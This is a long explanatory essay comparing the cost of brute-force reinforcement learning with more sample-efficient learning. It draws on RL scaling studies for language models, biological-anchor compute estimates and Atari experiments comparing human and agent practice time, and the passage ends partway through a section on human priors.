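# Could more efficient learning reach human level more cheaply than scaling up reinforcement learning?

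## What would make one way of learning cheaper than another?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by trial, error and reward. The system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Engineers have used it to build programs that beat the best human Go players, to teach robots to walk and, more recently, to improve the reasoning of large language models. Its main drawback is that it has usually needed far more practice than a person needs to learn the same thing. The standard remedy, brute-force RL, is to supply that practice with more trials and more computing power, using little built-in or earlier knowledge. The alternative is to find learners that get more out of each trial. Such a learner would, by definition, need less experience. It would not necessarily need less computation or cost less money, though people often treat the three as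 the same.

### Agents and rewards

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on RL in games, divides RL into an agent and an environment. The agent picks an action based on the environment's current state. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be positive or negative. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for one that collects as much reward as possible. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward is the win, loss or draw at the end. One action and the environment's response make up a step, or interaction. A complete run, such as a whole game, is an episode.

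Reinforcement learning takes many trials partly because rewards often arrive late. After losing a game, the agent has a single number by which to judge forty moves, and it needs many more games to work out which moves caused the loss. The agent also needs trials to explore. Plaat gives the example of a newcomer to a neighbourhood who has found one route to the supermarket. Trying another street will probably waste time today, but it is the only way to discover a shorter route.

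Algorithms differ in how they use experience. Model-free RL learns directly from real trials. In its simplest form it uses each trial once and discards it, while "off-policy" variants store old trials and reuse them. Model-based RL also learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, so the agent can plan or practise without acting in the real environment. Model-based methods often have better sample efficiency, meaning they reach a given level of performance with less experience. That holds only if the world model predicts well, and Plaat adds that accurate ones can be hard to build.

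### Parameters, compute and the starting point

Modern agents keep their policy in a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to these numbers, and each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). As a rule of thumb, the total for a training run is the number of parameters times the amount of data processed times a constant. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) puts the constant at 6 for language models and about 10 for the RL methods it studied, which run the network forward more often for each update. So a language model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training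 runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 (Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), which is nearly a million times as much.

A learner is more compute-efficient the fewer of these operations it needs to reach a given level. In RL, compute efficiency can easily differ from sample efficiency, because an agent may go over the same piece of experience once or many times, and each extra pass adds operations without adding experience.

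The cost of learning a task also depends heavily on what the network has already learned. An agent trained from scratch starts with random parameters and has to learn everything from the task itself. Large language models instead start with a long pretraining stage, in which they learn to predict a broad range of text, and then go through RL on particular kinds of problem. The two stages provide very different amounts of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a model learns from every token in pretraining, whereas in RL on problems with checkable answers it may have to generate thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback.

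A pretrained model can also learn a new task without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user types in the rules of an unfamiliar card game and three sample hands, the model may be able to play a fourth. This takes very little new data and no new training run, but it depends on a pretraining run that somebody has already paid for.

### Two meanings of "human-level"

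"Human-level learning" can mean that a system ends up as capable as a person, or that it learns new things from as little experience as a person does. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had reached at least human level in the first sense, regardless of how many practice games it had played. Whether it had reached human level in the second sense depends on that number.

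Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that only learning efficiency should be called intelligence. Chollet reasoned that a designer who can give a system unlimited prior knowledge or practice can make it highly skilled at almost any task, yet the system may still be unable to handle anything new. High skill is therefore weak evidence of an ability to learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in the series that grew out of this argument, puts people and AI systems into small environments they have never seen and counts the actions each needs to solve them. A system beats the test when it needs no more actions than people do. The count excludes the computing the system does between actions.

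Judging a machine by its performance and judging it by how efficiently it learns can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are already artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition checked, only the one based on performance supported the claim, and the one based on learning efficiency did not. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so I would not rely on the results for today's systems, but the distinction between performance and learning efficiency doesn't depend on them.

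The goal also matters for cost. Someone who only wants a capable system can use ten million trials if each one costs almost nothing, but someone who wants a robot to pick up a new job on site needs it to learn from a handful of attempts.

### A cost formula

The cost of learning one task, whatever the method, comes to:

**Cost per task = F/T + n(e + c)**

Here F is the cost of any one-time earlier training, such as pretraining, and T is the number of tasks that share it. The learner needs n interactions on the new task, each of which costs e to obtain and c in compute to learn from. Sample efficiency concerns only n. Compute efficiency concerns n × c, the task's share of earlier training, and any compute included in e, such as that used to run a simulator. The total cost in money includes every term.

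Researchers have published formulas similar to the n(e + c) part. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, express the environment's compute as the size of a neural network that would take as much compute to run. Total compute is then proportional to (N + Nₑ) × E, where N is the size of the agent's network, Nₑ the equivalent size of the environment, and E the number of interactions. They remark that RL research usually measures progress mainly by sample efficiency, which in effect counts the environment's compute and ignores the learner's. Their rule of thumb is that, when training from scratch, it is usually inefficient to use a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment.

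An invented example shows how much e matters. Agent A is a brute-force learner that needs 10,000,000 steps and uses 1 unit of compute on each. Agent B needs only 100,000 steps, a hundredth as many, but uses 200 units on each. Neither was trained earlier, so F is zero for both.

| | Cheap simulator (e = 0.1) | Break-even (e ≈ 1) | Real robot (e = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 11.0 million | 20.1 million | 1,010 million |
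| Agent B | 20.0 million | 20.1 million | 30 million |

B's hundredfold advantage in sample efficiency nearly doubles the bill in the simulator but cuts it by a factor of more than thirty on the robot. Only the price of a step differs between the two columns. B is cheaper when a step costs more than the break-even price of about 1.01 units, which is the extra compute B uses (10 million units) divided by the interactions it saves (9.9 million steps).

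### What a step costs in practice

For robots, the outer columns of the table do differ. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on safer trial and error, reports that eight million steps of simulated training took between about three and a half and five hours on four processor cores, depending on the robot. At the robots' control speed of twenty steps a second, the same practice on a physical machine would take about 111 hours. Physical machines also break. The paper's simulated four-legged robot fell 17,723 times in a preparatory stage, which was harmless in simulation but would be ruinous in a laboratory.

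Engineers already adjust their algorithms to how quickly they can collect new experience. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an off-policy method for robot control. With 1,024 simulated robots running in parallel, experience arrives so quickly that the program updates the network only twice for every 1,024 new steps. In slower simulators that run one robot at a time, it makes one update per step, about five hundred times as many per step, though on smaller batches of data. In the formula, this raises c to reduce n when e is higher.

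Rybkin and colleagues measured this exchange directly. They trained agents on 12 simulated control tasks, varied the number of updates per step of experience (call it σ), and recorded how much data D each setting needed to reach the same score. The results fitted a simple curve:

**D ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α**

where α and β are constants fitted to the tasks. More updates per step meant less data and more total compute. The term D_min is a floor: some minimum of experience is necessary however long the agent spends going over it, so each further round of updates saves less than the one before. To choose a point on the curve one needs a price, and the paper supplies one by adding up a total budget of compute plus δ times data, with δ as the cost of a unit of data relative to a unit of compute. The networks were small and the tasks all simulated. I would trust the shape of the curve more than any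 particular number on it.

Two training runs with equal FLOP can take quite different amounts of time. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that extra updates have to happen one after another, whereas a bigger network mostly adds work that chips can do in parallel. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly asks researchers to report steps, episodes, hours and computing cost separately.

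Tuning a given algorithm can trade data for compute, but a better algorithm can cut both. On a humanoid robot, Kim and colleagues got stable walking on flat ground after about 20 minutes of simulated training, compared with about three hours for PPO, a popular method that discards old experience. Walking on stairs took about four hours, compared with nearly twenty for PPO. The advantage was slight on simpler machines with fewer joints to control. By contrast, *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave two agents ten million steps each and found that the one that learns a world model took more clock time to reach high scores than the model-free one, because it had to build and run the model.

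The price of a step is different again for language models, where an interaction is a rollout, one complete attempt at a task such as repairing a piece of software. Somebody has to build the task and the program that grades it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that 64 attempts at a task, at half a million tokens each and $15 per million tokens, cost $480 in computing. Using the task for five rounds brings that to $2,400. Spread over those 320 attempts, the task itself adds about 60 cents to $6 to each, compared with $7.50 for computing. The estimate is rough, since it uses the retail price of one model and projects the length of attempts a year ahead. It also comes from a company that sells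 such tasks and gains if buyers think cheap ones are wasteful. Still, most of the $7.50 belongs under e, because the model has to write out its attempt before anyone can grade it, and writing it takes a lot of computation. Getting by with fewer attempts would therefore save both data and compute.

The remaining term is F/T, each task's share of the cost of earlier training. Suppose agent B learns quickly because of a pretraining run that cost 9,800 million units. On the real robot, B saves 980 million units per task compared with A, so ten tasks would cover the cost of pretraining and every later task would be a net saving. In the cheap simulator, B costs more than A even before pretraining is counted, so no number of tasks would cover it.

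## How much does brute-force reinforcement learning cost?

Two game-playing programs from 2019 show how much practice brute-force RL can use. AlphaStar, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, or roughly 18 years of play at about ten minutes a game. Versions of the program then played one another. DeepMind did not publish the total length of this self-play, but it can be estimated from the methods in its paper. Twelve training set-ups ran for 44 days, each taking in about 25,000 new steps a second, and a step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average. That comes to 4.2 × 10^11 seconds of game time, or about 13,300 years.

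OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game, in April 2019. OpenAI says it had played about 45,000 years of games against itself in ten months.

Such figures are a poor guide to cost in dollars, because game simulators are cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's summary of a forecasting report, puts the cost of training AlphaStar at over $1 million. If the cost were exactly $1 million, each year of StarCraft practice would have cost $75.

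### Evolution and a human lifetime as bounds

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that forecasting report in 2020 to estimate the compute needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce a human being, and called the possible answers biological anchors. Two of them serve as rough bounds.

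The lower bound counts what one brain does while growing up:

**10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP**

The estimate of the brain's speed comes from Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, who put it between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The middle value assumes 10^15 synapses (connections between nerve cells), each firing about once a second and doing one operation each time. The synapse count may be too high, since *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, uses 10^14. The other factor, 10^9 seconds, is about 32 years, and stopping at age 18 would give 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Carlsmith's range matters far more, since it puts the total anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives 10^27 for this anchor and 10^28 after adjustment. Those figures are higher than the multiplication gives, presumably because they include an allowance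 for machines learning less efficiently than brains.

The upper bound counts every nervous system since the first neurons:

**10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals × 10^5 FLOP per second each = 10^41 FLOP**

Here 10^16 seconds is about 320 million years, which is too short by a factor of about two, but that hardly matters at this precision. The average animal is a nematode, a tiny worm, because worms vastly outnumber animals with larger brains. Epoch AI reports ten times as many animals, but by the rule used for the human brain, a worm with several thousand synapses would do closer to 10^4 operations a second, so the product is still 10^41.

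The lifetime figure assumes that engineers can start with the brain structure of a newborn, which evolution has already found. The evolution figure assumes that finding such a structure takes a search as wasteful as natural selection. Even so, it omits the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in, so it includes c from the cost formula but not e.

Blind evolution requires seventeen orders of magnitude more computation than a single upbringing. If these are the most and least computationally demanding routes to a human-level learner, no shortcut could reduce the computation by more than that. Both limits are uncertain, though. Nobody has shown that brains learn with the least possible computation, and simulating the animals' world would raise the figure for evolution.

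Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%. She gave most of the weight to three estimates of what it would take to use 2020 methods to train a neural network as large as the brain. These estimates differ in the "horizon", roughly how much experience the learner needs before it can tell whether a change has helped.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute | Price at 2020 rates ($1 per 10^17 FLOP) |
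|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | $10 million |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 FLOP | $10 trillion |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 FLOP | $10 quadrillion |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 FLOP | $10 quintillion |
| All of evolution | 10^41 FLOP | $1 septillion |

These are Astral Codex Ten's rounded figures, and Epoch AI's central values for the three networks are somewhat higher. In this model, training is a thousand times more expensive if feedback takes a thousand times longer to arrive, so delayed feedback accounts for a large part of the cost of brute-force reinforcement learning.

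The largest training runs have used more than 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred times the central lifetime figure. If that figure is right, a machine that learned with as little compute as a person growing up would need less than a hundredth of what those runs used. The comparison can look very different when measured in experience. OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years, but OpenAI put its training at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a fifteenth of the central lifetime figure. It learned only one game, and it used so little compute because its network was tiny compared with a brain.

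Cotra's forecast has held up less well than the bounds. The report's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a reassessment from 2026, attributes most of the error to one number. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later data put the gain at about threefold a year. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the elaborate model depended on one or two such guesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach because a new method of building AI could make the brute-force estimates irrelevant. The reassessment finds that no such method had appeared by 2026, though it accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. These corrections mostly affect how quickly the industry can reduce the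 computation needed from the high estimates, and they leave the two counts of biological computation unchanged.

### How language models practise

At the leading AI companies, much of today's RL trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. Engineers call this RL with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a close variant. One round works like this:

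1. The training program picks a batch of problems, 48 in their usual setting.
2. The model writes 16 rollouts for each problem. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. For each problem, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
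5. The program adjusts the model's weights. Every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go.

The next round then begins with the changed model. In symbols, the advantage of attempt i is

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)**

where r stands for the rewards in the group. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives the same number, whether it was the decisive idea or a comma. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of groups.

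In Khatri and colleagues' usual setup, each attempt can run to 14,336 tokens, so one round of 768 attempts can use about 11 million tokens. From that round, the model trains on 768 right-or-wrong grades, which would fit in 96 bytes.

The number of attempts per problem varies widely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 rounds of 512 problems each on a set of 48,000, so each problem came up about twice and the model made about 34 attempts at it. For commercial models, *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the number at hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

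### How much a pass or fail can teach

Information theory sets a limit on what the model can learn from each verdict. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in finding out whether it succeeded is the entropy:

**H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

At a success rate of 50%, this comes to 1 bit, the maximum. At 1%, it comes to about 0.08 bits per attempt. A success then carries 6.64 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, so it contributes 0.066 bits to the average. A failure carries only 0.0145 bits, because it is the expected result, and contributes 0.014. The formula does not include the attempt's length, so a million-token attempt has the same limit as a ten-token one.

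Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this with pretraining in the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16 bits of information, but this falls to about 3 bits once the model can predict most of what comes next. A 10,000-token reinforcement learning attempt that ends in a pass or fail yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token attempt at most 0.000001. On these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token. Ord's own summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

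The calculation gives an upper limit on the information a model can learn, and Ord notes that the model may learn less in either kind of training. Graders can also raise the limit by awarding partial credit. Some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an answer was right is nearly always useful, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds a reply on this last point. All of the information in an RL reward is about success at the task, while most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to it. The essay's best evidence comes from training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts, which gives it a signal at every token. If the number of bits were what mattered, this should easily beat RL, but the essay reports that it does worse. It also points out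 that RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates, though that may still take many tokens, since ten of Khatri and colleagues' rounds could take 110 million. The essay calls itself speculative and gives no measurements of its own.

Cheng and colleagues' results fit the reply fairly well. Their 1.6 million attempts could have provided at most about 200 kilobytes of reward information, yet both models they trained scored higher on mathematics. They also had one model attempt 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after RL. It used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. Much of the training apparently went into choosing among methods the model already had, and picking one out of three takes only 1.6 bits. About 13% of the later attempts used an approach that didn't appear in the 16 earlier ones. Some of these approaches may be new,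 but 16 attempts can easily miss a method the model rarely uses.

The same essay accepts that RL could not teach a model language from scratch. Few bits are enough only if the base model already succeeds some of the time, so that RL has successful attempts to reinforce. The essay says that older game-playing agents needed an enormous amount of training because they had to learn everything from rewards. Cheap RL on language models therefore depends on pretraining, the F in the cost formula.

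Ord expects the shortage of information to limit breadth, with models becoming very good at what they practise but improving less elsewhere. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics reliably improved mathematics, but on many other tasks it improved one of the two models tested and worsened the other. On some tests, the trained model was more likely than the original to be right on its first try, yet solved fewer problems when each had 1,024 tries. On a planning task that was very hard for the original model, however, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

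### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) measuring how performance grows with RL compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on mathematics problems held back from training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

**R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. For ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, B was about 2 in one set of fits. With B at 2, a run makes 90% of its total gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. A run that stops at ten times C_mid therefore uses more than two-thirds of its compute to go from 90% to 99%.

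ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61, and it varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted the next 50,000. That is a good test, though it only extrapolates to twice the compute.

The curve separates gains in compute efficiency from gains in the performance ceiling. Most changes to the algorithm got the model to roughly the same ceiling with less compute, but a few raised the ceiling. For instance, computing the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in the starting recipe. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but also led to a higher ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, though pretraining it took more compute.

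Later work has questioned how soon the curve flattens. Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps, so each tenfold increase in steps produced the same gain. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 rounds of training, then continued training to round 350, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 rounds. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Predictions matched the results well for mathematics and less well for coding and planning. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line, and few public experiments run long enough to tell the two apart.

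Returns look much poorer on OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate that raising the score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Letting a trained model write longer answers achieved the same rise with 100 times as much compute per question. By contrast, a ScaleRL curve with B at 2 climbs from 20% to 80% of its total gain with four times the compute. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because Khatri and colleagues followed one model on one fixed set of problems up to its ceiling, while OpenAI's chart spans two generations of models. OpenAI's long, shallow line may be a series of short, steep curves, each starting when engineers raise the ceiling with a better model or harder problems. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because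 OpenAI left the absolute amounts of compute off its charts.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that Ord's estimate rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Ord's ratios describe what happens when a company adds compute to much the same method. They are a fair measure of brute force, but we can't infer much from them about what better methods will cost.

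### RL's share of the training bill

RL on language models initially used much less compute than pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, that much RL would cost $200,000. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

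The latest public estimate appears to be Ord's, from November 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close. Companies rarely publish the split, so this is an informed guess. The split also depends on whether compute is measured in chip time or FLOP. Chips are much less efficient at writing text one token at a time than at reading it, so an hour of RL uses fewer FLOP than an hour of pretraining.

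As RL's share of training compute grows, scaling RL up further increases the total by a larger proportion. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by about 9%. When the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A more efficient method also saves more as RL's share grows. A method that needed only a tenth of the RL compute would have saved about 3% of the training compute for R1-Zero, but it would save 45% for a model that splits its compute equally between RL and pretraining, and 82% for one that uses ten times as much on RL as on pretraining.

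## How much less experience do people need than game-playing agents, and why?

A language model starts reinforcement learning with a lot of knowledge from pretraining, so it is hard to tell how fast the reinforcement learning itself works. Video games allow a cleaner test, because an agent can start with random parameters and its score can be compared with that of a person playing the same game. Most of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s.

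### Hours against minutes

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) became the first program to reach human-level scores on a large number of Atari games. It takes in the screen image and the score, and its network estimates how much reward will eventually follow each possible action. Training then moves the estimate for the chosen action a little towards a target:

**target = r + γ × (highest estimate for any action on the next screen)**

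Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The method is model-free, and it is slow for several reasons. The value of a late reward spreads back through the estimates one step at a time. Plaat adds that the network has to learn both what the features on the screen are and how to respond to them. Engineers also keep each adjustment small, because large ones can prevent the training from converging.

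*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares DQN's practice with that of the professional games tester DeepMind used as its human standard. The tester practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame roughly eight more times from memory. With almost 500 times as much experience as the tester, it reached human level on 29 of 49 games.

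One of DQN's failures was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's average. An improved version that chose more carefully which memories to replay was barely better than random play after two hours. It reached 19% of the tester's average after 116 hours, 46% after 231, and eventually 83%.

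Two of the scientists who wrote the paper then tried Frostbite. After watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and playing for about five, they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points, close to the tester's average of 4,335. Within 20 minutes both had comfortably beaten that average. The improved DQN needed about ten thousand times as much play to reach a similar score. But these were single games by two people who had chosen Frostbite because agents were bad at it.

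Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test in *Human Learning in Atari*. They recruited 127 people online, asked each to play one unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes, and compared them with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. They picked two games where the fully trained agent does better than people (Amidar and Stargunner) and two where it does worse (Frostbite and Venture). On all four, people passed the agent's 115-hour score within a few minutes. On three, they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes.

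The study's learning curves somewhat overstate people's performance, because they compare each player's best score so far with a tester's average. Ordinary players also learned Frostbite more slowly than the two scientists had. They reached about 1,000 points after five minutes, or 23% of the tester's average. The improved DQN needed somewhat more than 116 hours to reach that score, so on these figures the ratio of its experience to theirs is nearer 1,500 to one than 10,000 to one.

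### From 78 billion frames to 390 million

For several years the best agents scored far above the tester on most Atari games but learned nothing on a few. In Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn a first point, and an agent that acts at random almost never gets that far. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the tester on all 57 games of a standard set. The agent adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations to the game's reward. It learns 32 policies, some mostly for exploring and others mostly for collecting points, and a controller shifts practice towards whichever ones are working.

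Agent57 passed the tester on every game, but the slowest one took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. MEME, an agent introduced in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), cut this to 390 million frames, or 75 days.

| Learner | Experience per game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | about 2 hours | sets the standard |
| DQN (2015) | 924 hours | human level on 29 of 49 games |
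| Agent57 (2020) | up to 41 years | above the tester on all 57 |
| MEME (2022) | up to 75 days | above the tester on all 57 |

The factor of 200 compares the number of frames each agent needed on its slowest game. Across individual games, the reduction averaged 63-fold, with a median of 35 and a range from 9 to 721. With 200 million frames per game, as many as DQN had, MEME outscored the human tester on 54 of the 57 games.

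MEME has no built-in knowledge of how the games work. Its most important change was to calculate the target in the formula above with the current network. Agents of this kind usually use an old copy of the network, because using the current one can make training unstable, but the old copy delays the spread of information about rewards. To limit instability, MEME skips any example that would push an estimate too far from the old copy's. It also trains all 32 policies on every piece of experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it.

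Some of the reduction in data came from using a deeper network and replaying stored experience more often. Both add computation per frame, so compute probably fell by less than data did. The 390 million frames also exclude the experiments the researchers used to tune MEME's settings on eight of the games, including Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. Even without counting those experiments, MEME needed about 900 times the tester's two hours on its slowest game. Other researchers limit agents to the same two hours, which Kapturowski and colleagues think steers research towards games where exploring is easy.

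### What counts as human level

All of these results rest on the scores that DeepMind's tester recorded in or before 2015. Researchers still use them, as in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). They convert an agent's points into a percentage:

**human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (tester − random play)**

In Pong, random play loses by 20.7 points on average and the tester won by 14.6, so a perfect 21–0 win counts as 118%. In Breakout, the tester averaged only 30.5 points, so an agent needs just 59.3 to score 200%. The threshold for "human-level" has also varied. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) notes that DQN's 29 "human-level" games were those where it reached at least 75%. Agent57 and MEME had to pass 100%.

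Critics object that someone with two hours of practice is still a beginner. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that the median human world record was about 4,400% on the same scale. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also argues that any claim of superhuman play should be judged against world records. Badia and colleagues accept that the tester's scores may understate what people can do, but keep them as a benchmark for reasonable performance. The 2017 learning curves support the critics, since newcomers would be unlikely to catch up with a real expert in 15 minutes.

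A stricter standard would not necessarily make people look more efficient. Agents would need more practice to reach it, but so would people, and record-holders have presumably played for far longer than two hours. A ratio of human to agent experience is meaningful only if the human score and practice time come from the same players.

An agent that matches a person's score after 900 hours may also have learned less about the game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Atari games for 200 million frames, then tested them on altered versions, most of them easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. Agents played worse against this weaker opponent because they had learned to judge the ball's height from the paddle, which normally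 follows the ball. Every type of agent lost a good part of its score across the altered games. The researchers also gave 128 people 10 to 15 minutes of practice on an original game, then tested them on that game and one altered version. People adapted far better than the agents did.

*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) avoids the problem of relying on a single tester. It had 20 people play eight simple games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. Agents then trained on exactly the same programs, using two standard model-free methods, PPO and IMPALA. At least one method matched the people's average on six games, taking from 1 million steps on a copy of Flappy Bird to 81 million on CoinRun, a running and jumping game. Neither matched it on the other two, CaveFlyer and VVVVVV. If the games ran at the usual 60 steps a second, people had about 6,000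 steps of practice per game, and the agents that succeeded needed between 170 and 13,500 times as many.

The experiment demonstrated new software, and nobody tuned the agents to particular games. Many participants had probably come across Flappy Bird or Breakout before. The human standard for comparison is also very low, because each person's score is an average that includes their first clumsy attempts.

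As in StarCraft, though, simulated practice is cheap. On one machine with four high-end chips, IMPALA averaged about 350,000 training steps a second. At that speed, 81 million steps take under four minutes and cost about 50 cents at $2 per chip-hour. PPO's million steps of Flappy Bird would take about 15 seconds, less time than the people spent playing.

### Taking people's knowledge away

In all of these comparisons, people start with knowledge that the agent lacks. An adult new to a game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad, while the agent doesn't even know that the screen contains objects. If that knowledge explains most of the difference in how much experience they need, the comparisons are weak evidence about which is the better learner.

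Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) by making people's knowledge useless. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and opens a door. They then redrew it in versions that gave fewer and fewer visual clues but kept the same layout and shortest route to the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the aim.

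| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects become plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above for empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
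| All visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

When objects are drawn as plain blocks, players can't tell a key from a spike. Only 42 of 120 people reached the key before the door, compared with nearly everyone in the original game. The misleading version confuses players further by drawing enemies as coins and ice cream, and the key and door as dangers.

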